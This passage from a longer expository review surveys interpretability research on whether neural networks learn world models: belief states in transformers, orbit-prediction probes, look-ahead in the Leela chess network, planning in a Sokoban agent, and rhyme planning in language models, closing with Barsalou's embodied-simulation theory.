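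In another version, the researchers kept the rules but scrambled the names of the squares. The directions for the two games then appeared unrelated, with an average similarity of 0.03. A single rotation in each layer raised the similarity to 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions given the same treatment, so the network had learned the same board for both games under different square names.

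Some openings are legal in both games of a pair but lead to different boards. Chawla and colleagues found a mechanism in the middle layers that represents which game is being played, and they could change which rules the network applied by steering it. This resembles Barsalou's clamp on the body of a pickup truck, because both games share one layout and a single value changes what follows from it.

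The networks had seen 20 million examples of each game, however, so a shared internal board may just be an efficient way to store two familiar environments. A frame should also make a new environment easier to learn. After a few hundred games of a third variant, a network with a frame for Othello-like games should predict legal moves much better than a network trained from scratch on the same games. A taxi network with a frame for cities should have a similar advantage in Boston. The inductive bias probe is a related test, but it retrains a network on new tasks from a familiar environment, while this test would use a new environment.

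## Whether accurate prediction requires a model of the process

The Othello and taxi networks learned boards and maps although training rewarded them only for predicting moves. One explanation is that accurate prediction makes a model unavoidable. The argument runs as follows:

1. A predictor can do as well as possible only if it distinguishes all histories that imply different futures.
2. Training brings networks close to the best possible predictions.
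3. Trained networks must therefore represent the hidden state of the process that produced their data.

A simple example shows why the first premise is plausible. Suppose a process repeatedly produces two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, so a predictor that discarded it would predict the second bit just as well. But it could then predict the third bit only at chance. Good prediction over time therefore requires keeping information that doesn't help predict the next step.

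This holds for a predictor that carries forward only a running summary, as a recurrent network does. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) note in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* that the implication is much less obvious for transformers. A transformer can look back at the first bit when needed, just as the language models looked back at the sentences about boxes.

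The second premise is true only on average, over data like the training data. If a distinction matters once in 10,000 tokens and ignoring it adds one unit of error each time, the average error rises by only 0.0001. Training then does little to make a network learn the distinction. The taxi network, for example, made most of its illegal moves in situations that its training data almost never included.

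Even if both premises are true, the conclusion is too strong. Many mechanisms can produce the same sequences with the same probabilities, so prediction alone can't distinguish them. *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues, 2025) allows that either surface statistics or a causal model might be enough for prediction. It suggests that training may favour the causal model because it is more compact, which doesn't mean that prediction requires it.

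### A belief state in numbers

Shai and colleagues tested the argument on small processes for which they could calculate the best possible predictions. One of them, Mess3, is like a letter-printing machine with three hidden settings. At each step, it keeps its setting with probability 0.9 or switches to either of the others with probability 0.05 each, then prints a letter. Setting 1 prints A with probability 0.85, and B and C with probability 0.075 each. Setting 2 favours B and setting 3 favours C in the same way.

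Someone who sees only the letters can't be sure of the setting but can keep a probability for each one. These three probabilities are the belief state, η. When the machine prints a letter x, Bayes' rule gives the new belief state:

η′ = η · T(x) / (sum of the entries of η · T(x))

T(x) is a table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a machine in setting i moves to setting j and prints x. Before the first letter, each setting has a probability of 1/3. If the machine prints A, the belief state becomes (0.85, 0.075, 0.075). Suppose that it then prints B:

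| Setting | Belief after A | After a possible switch | Chance of printing B | Product | Belief after A, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.773 | 0.075 | 0.058 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 0.075 | 0.114 | 0.85 | 0.097 | 0.59 |
| 3 | 0.075 | 0.114 | 0.075 | 0.009 | 0.05 |

The products add up to 0.163, the probability the observer should have assigned to B, and dividing each product by this total gives the last column. If the letters had come in the opposite order, the result would have been (0.59, 0.36, 0.05), so counting the letters isn't enough.

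Three probabilities that add up to 1 correspond to a point in a triangle, where each corner stands for certainty about one setting. The points for all possible sequences of letters form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

### The predicted pattern inside the network

Shai and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer on the letters alone, then fitted a linear map from its 64-dimensional residual stream to the belief states. The mapped activations formed the fractal, which became sharper as the network's predictions improved. The fractal also appeared when they fitted the map on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the belief states among the sequences before fitting, all the points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the map could not have produced the pattern by itself.

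In Mess3, each belief state implies different probabilities for the next letter, so a network that represented only its next prediction would show the same pattern. The process with the two random bits can distinguish such a network from one that represents belief states. There, distances between the network's internal states closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95) but matched differences in the next prediction much less well (R² = 0.31). The network had therefore kept distinctions that it did not yet need, although it could have recovered them later from the earlier input. This pattern appeared only when all the layers were combined.

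Shai and colleagues found by experiment that belief states are linearly readable in trained networks, but the theory does not guarantee this. They mention a hand-built transformer that predicts the same bits perfectly, yet its belief states are not linearly readable. They did not test whether their trained networks use the belief states, and the processes they studied had at most five hidden states.

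Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small Transformers Track Bayesian Evidence for Latent Common Causes*, tested both use and generalisation. Their networks received groups of three symbols, a cause and its two effects, in random order. The probability that an effect matched its cause was 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9, depending on which of three sets of symbols was used. At 0.8, one positive effect makes the odds of a positive cause 4 to 1, and two make them 16 to 1. A positive and a negative effect cancel out.

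For one set of symbols, the networks were never trained to predict the cause after both effects had appeared. They still predicted it much better than a random baseline, although their error was about ten times their overall average. When the researchers changed the networks' internal belief about the cause, the predictions changed as Bayes' rule requires.

Mohammadpour and Franke point out that the theory of optimal prediction doesn't predict this success, because it doesn't cover histories missing from training. They attribute the success to a code shared across all three sets, in which the networks' vectors separated causes from effects, and positive values from negative ones, in similar ways. This is closer to a frame than a belief state is, since the same arrangement of roles applies to different symbols.

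### Separate beliefs about separate parts

A belief state for a complicated world would be enormous. Five machines with three settings each have 3⁵ = 243 joint settings, so a joint belief takes 242 numbers (the last follows because the probabilities sum to 1). Separate beliefs take two numbers for each machine, or ten in total. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, investigated whether a transformer learns the joint belief or the separate ones. They ran three Mess3 processes and two of another kind side by side and combined the five outputs into one of 432 tokens, with nothing in the token to show that it had parts.

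After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the network's activations. Representing the beliefs separately should take 10 dimensions, while representing them jointly should take 135. The beliefs about different processes also lay in nearly perpendicular directions. Networks with 480 dimensions gave similar results, so a lack of space can't explain why the network kept the beliefs separate.

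The researchers then replaced some of the tokens with random ones. Each token now carried information about all five processes or about none, and an observer couldn't tell which. This makes beliefs about the processes depend on each other, so a network that represents them separately predicts less accurately. Even so, within a few hundred training steps, the networks settled close to the separate form, using about ten dimensions. They stayed there when 20% of the tokens were random, but at higher noise levels they later added dimensions and recovered the lost accuracy.

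This tendency toward separate parts may explain why language models store some attributes in something like slots. But separate beliefs can lose the links between attributes that a frame needs. Suppose a text makes it equally likely that a vehicle is a two-door pickup or a four-door family car. A joint belief gives each of these a probability of 0.5. Separate beliefs give 0.5 to "pickup" and 0.5 to "two doors", which implies a probability of 0.25 for a two-door family car.

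The weights could still contain the link and apply it once the text identifies the vehicle. In another experiment, each process depended on the outputs of the ones before it, and the networks again learned separate beliefs. A frame should also be reusable. Shai and colleagues could have tested this with the three Mess3 processes, because a network could update its beliefs about all three with one set of rules, but they studied the geometry of the beliefs and not the update rules.

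### The inductive bias probe

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, looked for world models in the way a network learns new tasks. Someone who thinks about Othello in terms of the board will give the same answer to any question about the board after two games that reach the same position. The inductive bias probe checks for this in four steps:

1. Choose a world model that assigns a state, such as a board, to every input.
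2. Give each state a random answer, 0 or 1, and collect 100 examples.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on these examples and record its answers to new inputs.
4. Repeat this with 100 sets of random answers and compare the answers to pairs of inputs.

One score measures how often inputs in the same state get the same answer, and the other measures how often inputs in different states get different answers. Both are 1 for a perfect result and 0 for an uninformative one.

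A transformer trained on Othello scored 0.70 and 0.62, while one with no previous training scored 0.71 and 0.84, so learning Othello had not helped. The trained network was especially likely to confuse different boards that allow the same legal moves. Vafa and colleagues suggest that it learns only enough about the board to find the next move.

In a separate test, however, they fine-tuned both transformers to say which colour had more discs on the board. The one trained on Othello was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for the other. Evidently, the probe did not detect something the model had learned from Othello that helped it answer a new question about the board.

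### Accurate orbits and a nonsensical law

In their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict the planets' next coordinates from earlier ones, recorded at regular intervals. Its mean squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from guessing that each planet stays where it is.

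They then fine-tuned copies of the network on simple functions of the planets' masses, relative positions and velocities. The copies often gave similar answers for very different states and different answers for similar ones. Next, they fine-tuned the network to predict the force of gravity between a planet and its sun:

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

Vafa and colleagues looked for the law behind the network's predictions using symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 · m₁)), which doesn't include distance. When they gave a simple prediction method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same search recovered Newton's law every time. They conclude that the network had learned piecemeal heuristics.

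This conclusion is open to doubt. In the simulation, a planet's acceleration depends on its sun's mass and its distance from the sun, but not on its own mass. Its path therefore contains no information about its own mass, which is needed to calculate the force. Vafa and colleagues reduced this problem by including two known forces from each test orbit in the fine-tuning data. They also got a wrong formula after training a network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, so the missing mass probably doesn't explain the whole failure. But the comparison method received the masses directly, which gave it an advantage.

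Fine-tuning also changes the network it is supposed to measure. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the orbit experiment with the network's weights frozen and trained only a linear probe. The probe recovered the inverse-square law on orbits unlike those in training. Fine-tuning made the deeper layers discard quantities that change along an orbit, such as speed and distance, and rely on constants such as mass. Fine-tuning can also make a network look better than it is. One network predicted a simulated supernova badly, but after fine-tuning it estimated the explosion's energy fairly accurately.

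So the nonsensical formulas are weak evidence about what the original network had learned. The linear probe is also inconclusive. Internò and colleagues trained the probe on the true forces, and it might recover them from any activations that track distance, whether or not the network uses forces to predict orbits.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found a more specific fault. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each its own token, with a random vector at the start of training. The network had to learn which intervals were neighbours, and did so only roughly. The best linear map from its token vectors to the true coordinates had an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds. It is hard to see how the network could calculate forces from such inaccurate distances, unless later layers improved on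 them by combining many positions.

Liu and colleagues then trained transformers on the coordinates as ordinary numbers, adding noise during training to stop small errors from building up. What these networks learned depended on how far back they could look. With a long history, they fitted an ellipse to the earlier positions and continued the curve, much as Kepler did. When attention could reach only the most recent positions, the networks came to represent the gravitational force. Two positions are enough for this, because over a short time step Δt, Newton's law gives

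r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) − Δt² · GM · r(t) / |r(t)|³

Here r is the planet's position relative to its sun, and M is the sun's mass. The planets obeyed the same law in both cases, so the process alone did not determine which model the network learned. This is the clearest counterexample to the idea that good prediction leads to one particular model of the process.

### Which calculation a network learns

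Kantamneni, Liu and Tegmark (2024), in *How Do Transformers "Do" Physics?*, studied a simpler system, a weight that bounces on a spring without friction. They trained 25 small transformers to predict the weight's next position x and velocity v from earlier ones, and compared three methods that the networks might have learned. One is exact:

x(next) = cos(ωΔt) · x + sin(ωΔt)/ω · v

v(next) = −ω · sin(ωΔt) · x + cos(ωΔt) · v

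Here ω is the frequency of the spring. The table of four coefficients is a matrix exponential. The other two methods are approximations. A Taylor expansion adds up the first few terms of a series, and a linear multistep method combines values from several earlier times. Both work well only for short time steps. A weight released at x = 1 should be at −1 after half an oscillation, but a third-order Taylor expansion puts it at −3.9.

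The researchers checked whether each method's coefficients could be read from the activations, whether they were more readable in networks that predicted better, and how much of the variation in the activations they explained. They then replaced activations with ones calculated from the coefficients alone. The coefficients of all three methods were readable to some extent, but the exact method did best on every test. With activations calculated from its coefficients, 18 of the 25 networks still predicted better than guessing the average would. Changing the time step used to calculate the coefficients also changed the predictions in the right way.

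Kantamneni and colleagues suspect that the other two methods were readable only as by-products of the exact method. When they generated artificial activations from the exact method alone, the other methods' coefficients were about as readable as in the real networks. The evidence for the exact method was much weaker for springs with friction, where its coefficients explained at most 16% of the variation in any activation, compared with at most 78% without friction.

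The frictionless result shows that a network trained to predict can learn a general rule. The networks also worked for frequencies outside the training range. But the rule doesn't include force. It calculates where the weight on the spring will be at the next moment directly, without calculating how hard the spring pulls in between.

### What a capable agent must contain

A mathematical result about agents, systems that choose actions to achieve goals, seems to offer a stronger guarantee. Suppose a robot can push a stiff door that sometimes opens. An experimenter asks it to push the door 100 times and lets it choose between two goals, having the door open at most k times or more than k times. The robot's first action commits it to one of them. If a competent robot switches from "more than k" to "at most k" when k reaches about 70, the door must open about 70% of the time.

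Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, used choices like this to prove that anyone who can question a sufficiently capable agent can recover the probability p of every outcome of every action. The error of the estimate is at most

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Here n is the largest number of subgoals that the agent can handle in sequence, and δ is the largest fraction by which its chance of success falls short of the best possible. For p = 0.7 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 when n is 101 and 0.02 when n is 1,001.

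The proof assumes an environment with a finite number of states, each reachable from every other, and probabilities that never change. It also assumes that the agent observes the whole state and doesn't choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes these last two assumptions and shows that competence at a narrower range of goals is enough.

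The theorem's guarantee does not extend to agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues proved that such an agent can be optimal even if nothing about the environment's transition probabilities can be inferred from its choices. A network that predicts the next token differs because it outputs probabilities directly. In that sense it is trivially a model of its text, but this does not show how it computes those probabilities.

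The same is true of the agents in the theorem. The proof makes no assumption about how an agent works, so it would also apply to an impossibly large table that listed a good action for every goal and history. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they have shown only that the agent's choices encode a model. The next section covers whether agents use such models to plan.

### A sufficient summary of the past

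Accurate prediction guarantees only that a network preserves, somewhere between its input and output, the distinctions that affect what comes next in sequences like those it trained on. The network can discard everything else. The preserved distinctions form a sufficient summary of the past, which a transformer can assemble from the text as needed.

Such a summary need not contain a law. An ellipse fitted to a planet's past positions predicts its motion as well as a force law does, as long as nothing disturbs the planet. If a passing star deflects it, the force law will still work once the star has gone, but the old ellipse will be wrong.

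A summary need not be a frame either. To predict texts about vehicles, a language model has to distinguish pickups from hatchbacks, because different words tend to follow each. It could do this with an unrelated internal state for each vehicle and lose no accuracy on familiar ones. The pressure towards shared slots comes instead from networks' tendency to represent parts separately, and perhaps from limited space. For ten attributes with three possible values each, storing a separate probability distribution for each attribute takes 20 numbers, while storing one joint distribution takes 59,048.

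That saving depends on treating the attributes as independent, so it gives no reason to expect a network to learn the links between attributes that a frame also needs. Training does reward a network for learning that pickups tend to have cargo beds, but it would reward a simple association between the two equally.

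## Whether networks represent possible futures before acting

A network looks ahead if it represents states that have not occurred and chooses an action because of them. Activations that correlate with later actions are not enough to show this. Suppose a driver moves into the left lane outside a bakery and turns left two streets later. A regular passenger could predict the turn from the lane change, whether the driver was thinking about the turn or just changes lanes at the bakery out of habit. Telling the driver before reaching the bakery that the side street is closed would distinguish the two, because only a driver acting from habit would still change lanes.

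A probe that predicts a network's later moves doesn't show that the network uses that information to choose its present move. To show look-ahead, researchers have to change the represented future and check whether the present action changes with it. They also have to show that the network computed that future rather than copying it from the input. The taxi network's goal compass affects its moves, for example, but it points to a destination that the input already contains.

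### Systems built to look ahead

Some systems look ahead by design. MuZero, a game-playing program that Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) described in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, combines a search procedure with three learned functions:

s₀ = h(observations so far)

(r_k, s_k) = g(s_(k−1), a_k)

(p_k, v_k) = f(s_k)

The function h turns the board or screen into an internal state. The function g takes a state and a possible action a, and predicts the immediate reward r and the next state. For any state, f estimates which actions are promising (p) and how much total reward will follow (v). In each rollout step, the system picks an action, uses g to predict the next state and uses f to evaluate it. Repeating this produces a series of imagined states without advancing the real game.

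A made-up case shows how an imagined state can change a decision. Suppose that each step into the future multiplies rewards by 0.9. MuZero predicts that moving left brings 1 point and a state worth 2, while moving right brings no points and a state worth 3:

left = 1 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.8

right = 0 + 0.9 × 3 = 2.7

Left looks slightly better. But a second step along the right-hand branch predicts a reward of 4, followed by a state worth 1:

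right = 0 + 0.9 × 4 + 0.81 × 1 = 4.41

So the program goes right. (The real search combines many such rollouts, 800 for each move in board games.)

MuZero's designers chose its three-part structure, its search and the quantities it predicts. Its functions were learned in training, including whatever g captures of the rules of Go. MuZero matched AlphaZero, an earlier program that was given the rules. Its internal states don't have to resemble a board, because they are trained only to be useful for predicting rewards, values and actions.

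Extra search helped MuZero much less in Atari games than in Go, and in Atari it played well even when it took its network's first suggestion without searching further. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that the network had absorbed the benefits of search during training. If so, a network trained with search can later choose good moves without looking ahead, and good moves alone can't show whether it did.

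Agents in the Dreamer family also learn a model of their environment, but are designed to roll it forward mainly for practice. *DreamTest* (2026) explains that the current observation helps determine the model's internal state during real experience, whereas during imagination the model predicts each state from the previous state and action, without new observations. Reinforcement learning, which makes actions more likely when they lead to reward, then improves the agent's choices inside these imagined episodes. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) separates this practice from acting, when the agent uses observations to keep track of its current state. A trained Dreamer agent can therefore act well because of futures it imagined during training, without imagining any when it chooses an action.

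*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reported that Dreamer was the first algorithm to collect diamonds in the video game Minecraft from scratch without human data. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduced Dreamer 4, which collected diamonds, a task that takes more than 20,000 mouse and keyboard actions, without playing the real game during training. According to the overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024, since updated), the world model learned from 2,500 hours of recorded human play, and the agent started by imitating the players. The designers withheld the agent's current task from the world model, which might otherwise have predicted a diamond because the task was to find one, rather than because the agent's actions would uncover it.

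More recent work modifies the rollouts or uses them for other purposes. *Probabilistic Dreaming for World Models* (2026) notes that Dreamer follows one sampled future at a time, and tests keeping several incompatible futures in parallel. *DreamTest* uses imagined episodes to look for situations where a trained agent would fail. However, imagined episodes are only as accurate as the model that generates them. *Dream to Remember* (2026), which trains robots partly on imagined episodes, judged one of its world models too inaccurate to optimise an agent inside it.

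### Leela without its search

Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, normally combines a network with a tree search like MuZero's. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studies the network without the search. The network is a 15-layer transformer that receives a position and chooses a move in one pass. Its design does not require it to represent later positions, but it was trained on the results of searches, so training favored reproducing what look-ahead would find.

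Jenner and colleagues started with 900,000 puzzles that have a single winning move. They discarded those that a weaker version of Leela could solve and those that Leela itself got wrong, which left about 22,500. In one, White lets Black's pawn capture a knight on g6 so that White's rook can then give checkmate on h4.

Leela treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so the researchers could look for the third move at the square where the piece would land. They made a small change to each position that greatly altered Leela's choice but barely affected the weaker network's. Then they patched activations from the changed position into the original, one square at a time, and measured the effect on the log odds of the right move, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability Leela assigns to that move.

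At layer 10, patching the third move's square lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Leaving aside the first move's square and the square that differed between the positions, patching the most influential other square in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

They also found an attention head in layer 12 that often carries information from the third move's square to the first move's. Deleting that one link lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than deleting the head's 4,095 other links together. A simple probe, given the first move's square, identified the third move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights.

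This is strong evidence that a future move affects Leela's present choice, at least in positions where one would most expect it. In 83% of the selected puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the same square as the first move, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% of all puzzles before selection. The results were weaker in the other puzzles.

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) extended the tests to the fifth and seventh moves. The seventh move could be decoded only weakly, though still better than from a random network. Cruz also tested Leela on 609 puzzles where it was roughly undecided between two good first moves. Disrupting the third move of one line often made Leela more likely to play the first move of the other. We would expect this if the network compares two possible futures, although Cruz could not rule out sophisticated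 pattern matching.

Leela can also represent a winning continuation and then not play it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, found 8,648 puzzles in which the right move was Leela's top choice at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. Leela still showed the signs of look-ahead in these puzzles. Probes could identify the third move up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% in solved puzzles, and patching that move's square still had an effect. But the last layers favoured safer, quieter moves. Steering the network away from that preference let it solve 71.7% of these puzzles. Whether a network plays the right move is therefore poor evidence of whether it looked ahead.

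### Plans in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each box is on a target. Boxes can't be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Several groups have studied a recurrent network called DRC, which learned the game by reinforcement learning with no built-in search or world model. Before each action, the network runs its state through the same three layers three times.

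In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) say that an agent plans only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts. They trained linear probes to predict, for each square, the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it, if it ever did. These predictions, drawn as arrows on the grid, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. Other probes predicted the agent's own path.

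To test whether the agent uses these plans, the researchers built levels with a short route and a long one. They edited the activations to mark the short route as "never" used and to point towards the start of the long route. After edits to the third layer, the agent took the long route itself in 98.8% of cases and moved a box along it in 80.6%. With edits in random directions, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%. The effect on boxes was weaker in the first layer, at 56.2% compared with 31.5% for random edits.

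The plans also improve when the agent has more time to compute. When Bush and colleagues made the agent stand still for five steps, the decoded plan predicted its later actions more accurately. Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, found that six extra steps of computation at the start of a level raised the share of levels solved by 4.7%. Normally, the agent sometimes walks in a circle near the start of a level, although every step reduces its reward. Giving it the six extra steps removed about three quarters of these circles, so most of them seem to be a way of getting more time to compute.

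A later study, *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), worked out much of the mechanism. The network has separate sets of activations, or channels, for pushes in each direction, with one number for each square. It builds a route as follows:

1. It activates likely pushes next to the boxes and the targets.
2. Learned weights extend these fragments square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
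3. Walls produce negative values, which travel back along a blocked route and erase it.
4. Where two routes for a box compete, the stronger one suppresses the weaker.

When the researchers erased what 37 of these channels had stored from earlier steps, the share of levels solved fell by 41.3%. Erasing 37 channels that don't hold routes lowered it by 10.5%. The weights in step 2 encode how each push changes a box's position, so they form part of a transition model like MuZero's g, though the network wasn't explicitly trained to learn one.

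It is less clear whether the network evaluates its plans. The 2024 study found no sign that it calculates a value for each rival plan, though with low confidence. The later study found that the network tends to choose shorter routes because their two ends meet sooner, and that the route channels don't represent length at all. The network meets Bush and colleagues' second condition only loosely, since an obstacle can eliminate a route but the network doesn't seem to compare how good the routes are.

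### Choosing a rhyme in advance

A language model writing a rhyming couplet could choose the last word of the second line before starting that line, or only when it reaches the end. In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku represented candidate rhymes at the line break and that changing the candidates changed the line it wrote. Attempts to find this in open models have had mixed results.

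*What's the plan?* (2026) divides implicit planning into two stages. In forward planning, the model represents a word it has not yet written. In backward planning, that representation affects the words leading up to it. For example, a model that already represents "accountant" as the coming word should write "an" rather than "a" before it. The study reports evidence of implicit planning across 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

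*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) tested the two stages separately in Qwen3 models. When the models' rhyme features were steered towards a new sound at the end of the first line, the models with 8 to 14 billion parameters ended the second line with the new rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen then kept the middle of that second line, removed the steering and had the models finish the line again. The models returned to the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time. The first line still favoured that rhyme, but it should have been harder to reach if the middle of the second line had been written to lead up to the new one. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models lack strong backward planning, though they note that their choice of examples inflates the 60% figure.

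Changing the end of the first line may not test forward planning, because a transformer can look back at that line when it needs a rhyme. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) distinguished planning ahead from looking back by examining the line break as well as the word that ends the first line. In three families of models, probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break, and more easily in larger models. But patching the line break had almost no effect on the rhyme except in Gemma 3 27B. The other models kept relying on the last word of the first line. In Gemma 3 27B, the influence on the rhyme shifted from that word to the line break around layer 30, mostly through five attention heads.

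*Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) found that changing the line break had no effect on the rhyme in any model or pair of rhymes it tested. It also found that steering along random directions has a much smaller effect than steering along rhyme features, but both have most of their effect close to where the model writes the rhyme. The location of an effect is therefore weak evidence that the model has a plan there.

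In most of the open models, the rhyme that can be read from the activations at the line break seems to match the word the model later writes without causing it. Gemma 3 27B seems to be an exception, and these results don't rule out planning in Claude or in larger models.

### A sequence or a single association

Even when a represented future affects the present choice, the network might not have simulated the steps in between. Leela could have learned that a knight sacrifice tends to work when a rook can reach a certain square. That square would then strongly affect Leela's choice, and a probe could read the rook's move from it, even if the network hadn't followed a line of play. In a simulated sequence, by contrast, each step depends on the ones next to it, so intervening on one step should also change its neighbors.

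| Intervention | Expected from a sequence | Expected from one association | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block what follows from the third move (Leela) | The first move becomes less likely | Little change | Log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of puzzles |
| Mark only the start of a new route (Sokoban) | The rest of the route fills in | Only the marked step changes | The agent usually completed the new route |
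| Strengthen the weights that extend routes (Sokoban) | Longer routes become possible | No longer routes | The agent solved a 40 × 40 level after training on 10 × 10 levels |
| Change the coming rhyme (Qwen3) | Earlier words adapt to it | Only the rhyme changes | Little sign that earlier words adapt |

The test on Leela used attention heads that follow the moves of particular pieces. When the third move was a rook move, Jenner and colleagues blocked the rook heads from carrying information out of the square where the rook would land, except back to the square it came from. Leela could still represent the move but not what the rook would do next. Blocking the heads for other pieces had little effect, so the network appears to use the consequences of a move that has not been played.

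A rich enough association could still depend on those consequences. Cruz provides some evidence against this explanation. The layer-12 head responds to the same pattern of squares whether it occurs in moves one to three, three to five or five to seven, which suggests a reusable step rather than a separate rule for each depth. However, a simulated line of play should depend on the opponent's reply, and that reply has little direct effect when it lands on a different square from the other moves. Jenner and colleagues suggest that the reply may usually be too obvious to matter. A better test would change the reply that Leela represents and check whether its represented third move changes accordingly.

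The evidence that a network represents a sequence of future steps is much stronger in Sokoban. A blocked square erases the steps leading to it, and two routes stay active together when researchers delete the weights through which they compete. A single association between a level and its solution would not explain either result. When Bush and colleagues edited the start of the long route, the rest of the decoded plan changed, as did the agent's next move.

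This is partly the result of a design choice. The architecture applies the same weights at every square, so the network had to learn how a push to the right works only once. Still, the result resembles Barsalou's distinction between a frame and its simulations. The weights hold general knowledge about pushing boxes, and the activations hold a temporary, partial representation of what will happen to the boxes in one level. Viewed as a frame, the general knowledge has almost no slots beyond position and direction, since every box in Sokoban is the same.

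## Whether internal simulation uses perceptual representations

The strongest claim in Barsalou's theory is that people think about things partly with the same systems they use to perceive and act on them. For example, someone remembering the taste of a lemon would use some of the brain areas that respond when they actually taste one.

Barsalou (2016), in *On Staying Grounded and Avoiding Quixotic Dead Ends*, explains simulation as neural reuse. When a person thinks about a banana's colour, part of the pathway for colour vision acts much as it does when the person sees a banana. The reuse is partial and varies from task to task. Barsalou expects language and more abstract combinations of the senses to contribute to concepts, along with sensory and motor representations. He rejects the idea that the brain thinks in amodal symbols, which would relate only arbitrarily to what they stand for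 and could support thought without help from perception.

### The dispute over the human evidence

Much of the behavioural evidence comes from a task in which people read a sentence such as "He hammered the nail into the wall", see a picture of a nail, and say whether the sentence mentioned the object. This sentence implies a horizontal nail, whereas "into the floor" would imply a vertical one. Zwaan and Pecher (2012), in *Revisiting Mental Simulation in Language Comprehension*, repeated several of these experiments online. People responded faster when the picture matched the implied orientation, shape or colour, and the effect was larger for shape than for orientation. The original colour studies had found faster responses to mismatches, but van Zuijlen, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic mental simulation in native and non-native speakers*, also found a clear advantage for matching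 colours after removing a pattern in earlier tests that could have helped people guess the answer.

These results don't show that people need a mental picture to understand the sentence. Bradford Mahon and Alfonso Caramazza have proposed that people understand it with amodal concepts and that activity then spreads to perceptual areas, which would also produce a faster response to the horizontal nail. *Embodied Processing at Six Linguistic Granularity Levels* explains that brain imaging has the same problem, because activity in a perceptual area during reading could follow understanding instead of contributing to it.

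Brain damage provides a more direct test. If people understand "kick" partly with the motor system, damage to that system should impair their understanding. *Neurosurgical lesions to sensorimotor cortex do not impair action verb processing* reports no such impairment. Barsalou replies to findings like this that patients may rely instead on what the action looks like, or on language. He accepts that damage should have some effect once researchers control for these substitutes. His reply is reasonable, but it makes the theory hard to refute in people, because they usually have another way to understand the word. In a network, researchers can see which parts process a sentence and can switch any of them off.

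### What reuse would mean in a network

A model trained only on text perceives only tokens. It uses the same layers to read text and to continue it, so in a narrow sense it reuses its perceptual system whenever it generates text. It might qualify for the exception Barsalou made for networks that perceive and think with the same units. But it would be simulating only text, since it has no visual system with which to simulate the look of a truck. The remaining question is how much of the structure of sensory experience it can recover from language.

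In a model that also processes images, reusing perceptual representations would mean that features involved in processing a picture of a truck become active when the model reads about a truck, and that its answers depend on them. Similar arrangements of concepts in the two cases would not be enough to show reuse. *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space* (2025) found that people's similarity judgements of captions closely mirror their judgements of the scenes described, and match representations based on language models better than those of the other models tested. Language evidently preserves much of the similarity between scenes, so separate systems for words and images could arrange concepts similarly without sharing any components.

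### Sensory and motor ratings

In *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to rate 4,442 words on 18 scales, such as how pleasant a word is and how strongly people experience what it describes through smell or leg movements. GPT-3.5 was trained only on text, while GPT-4 was also trained on images. The table shows how closely each model's ranking of the words matched the ranking from average human ratings, where 1 is a perfect match.

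| Scale | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion, salience and ease of imagining (median of 7 scales) | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| Senses and movement (median of 11 scales) | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Foot and leg movement | 0.38 | 0.58 |
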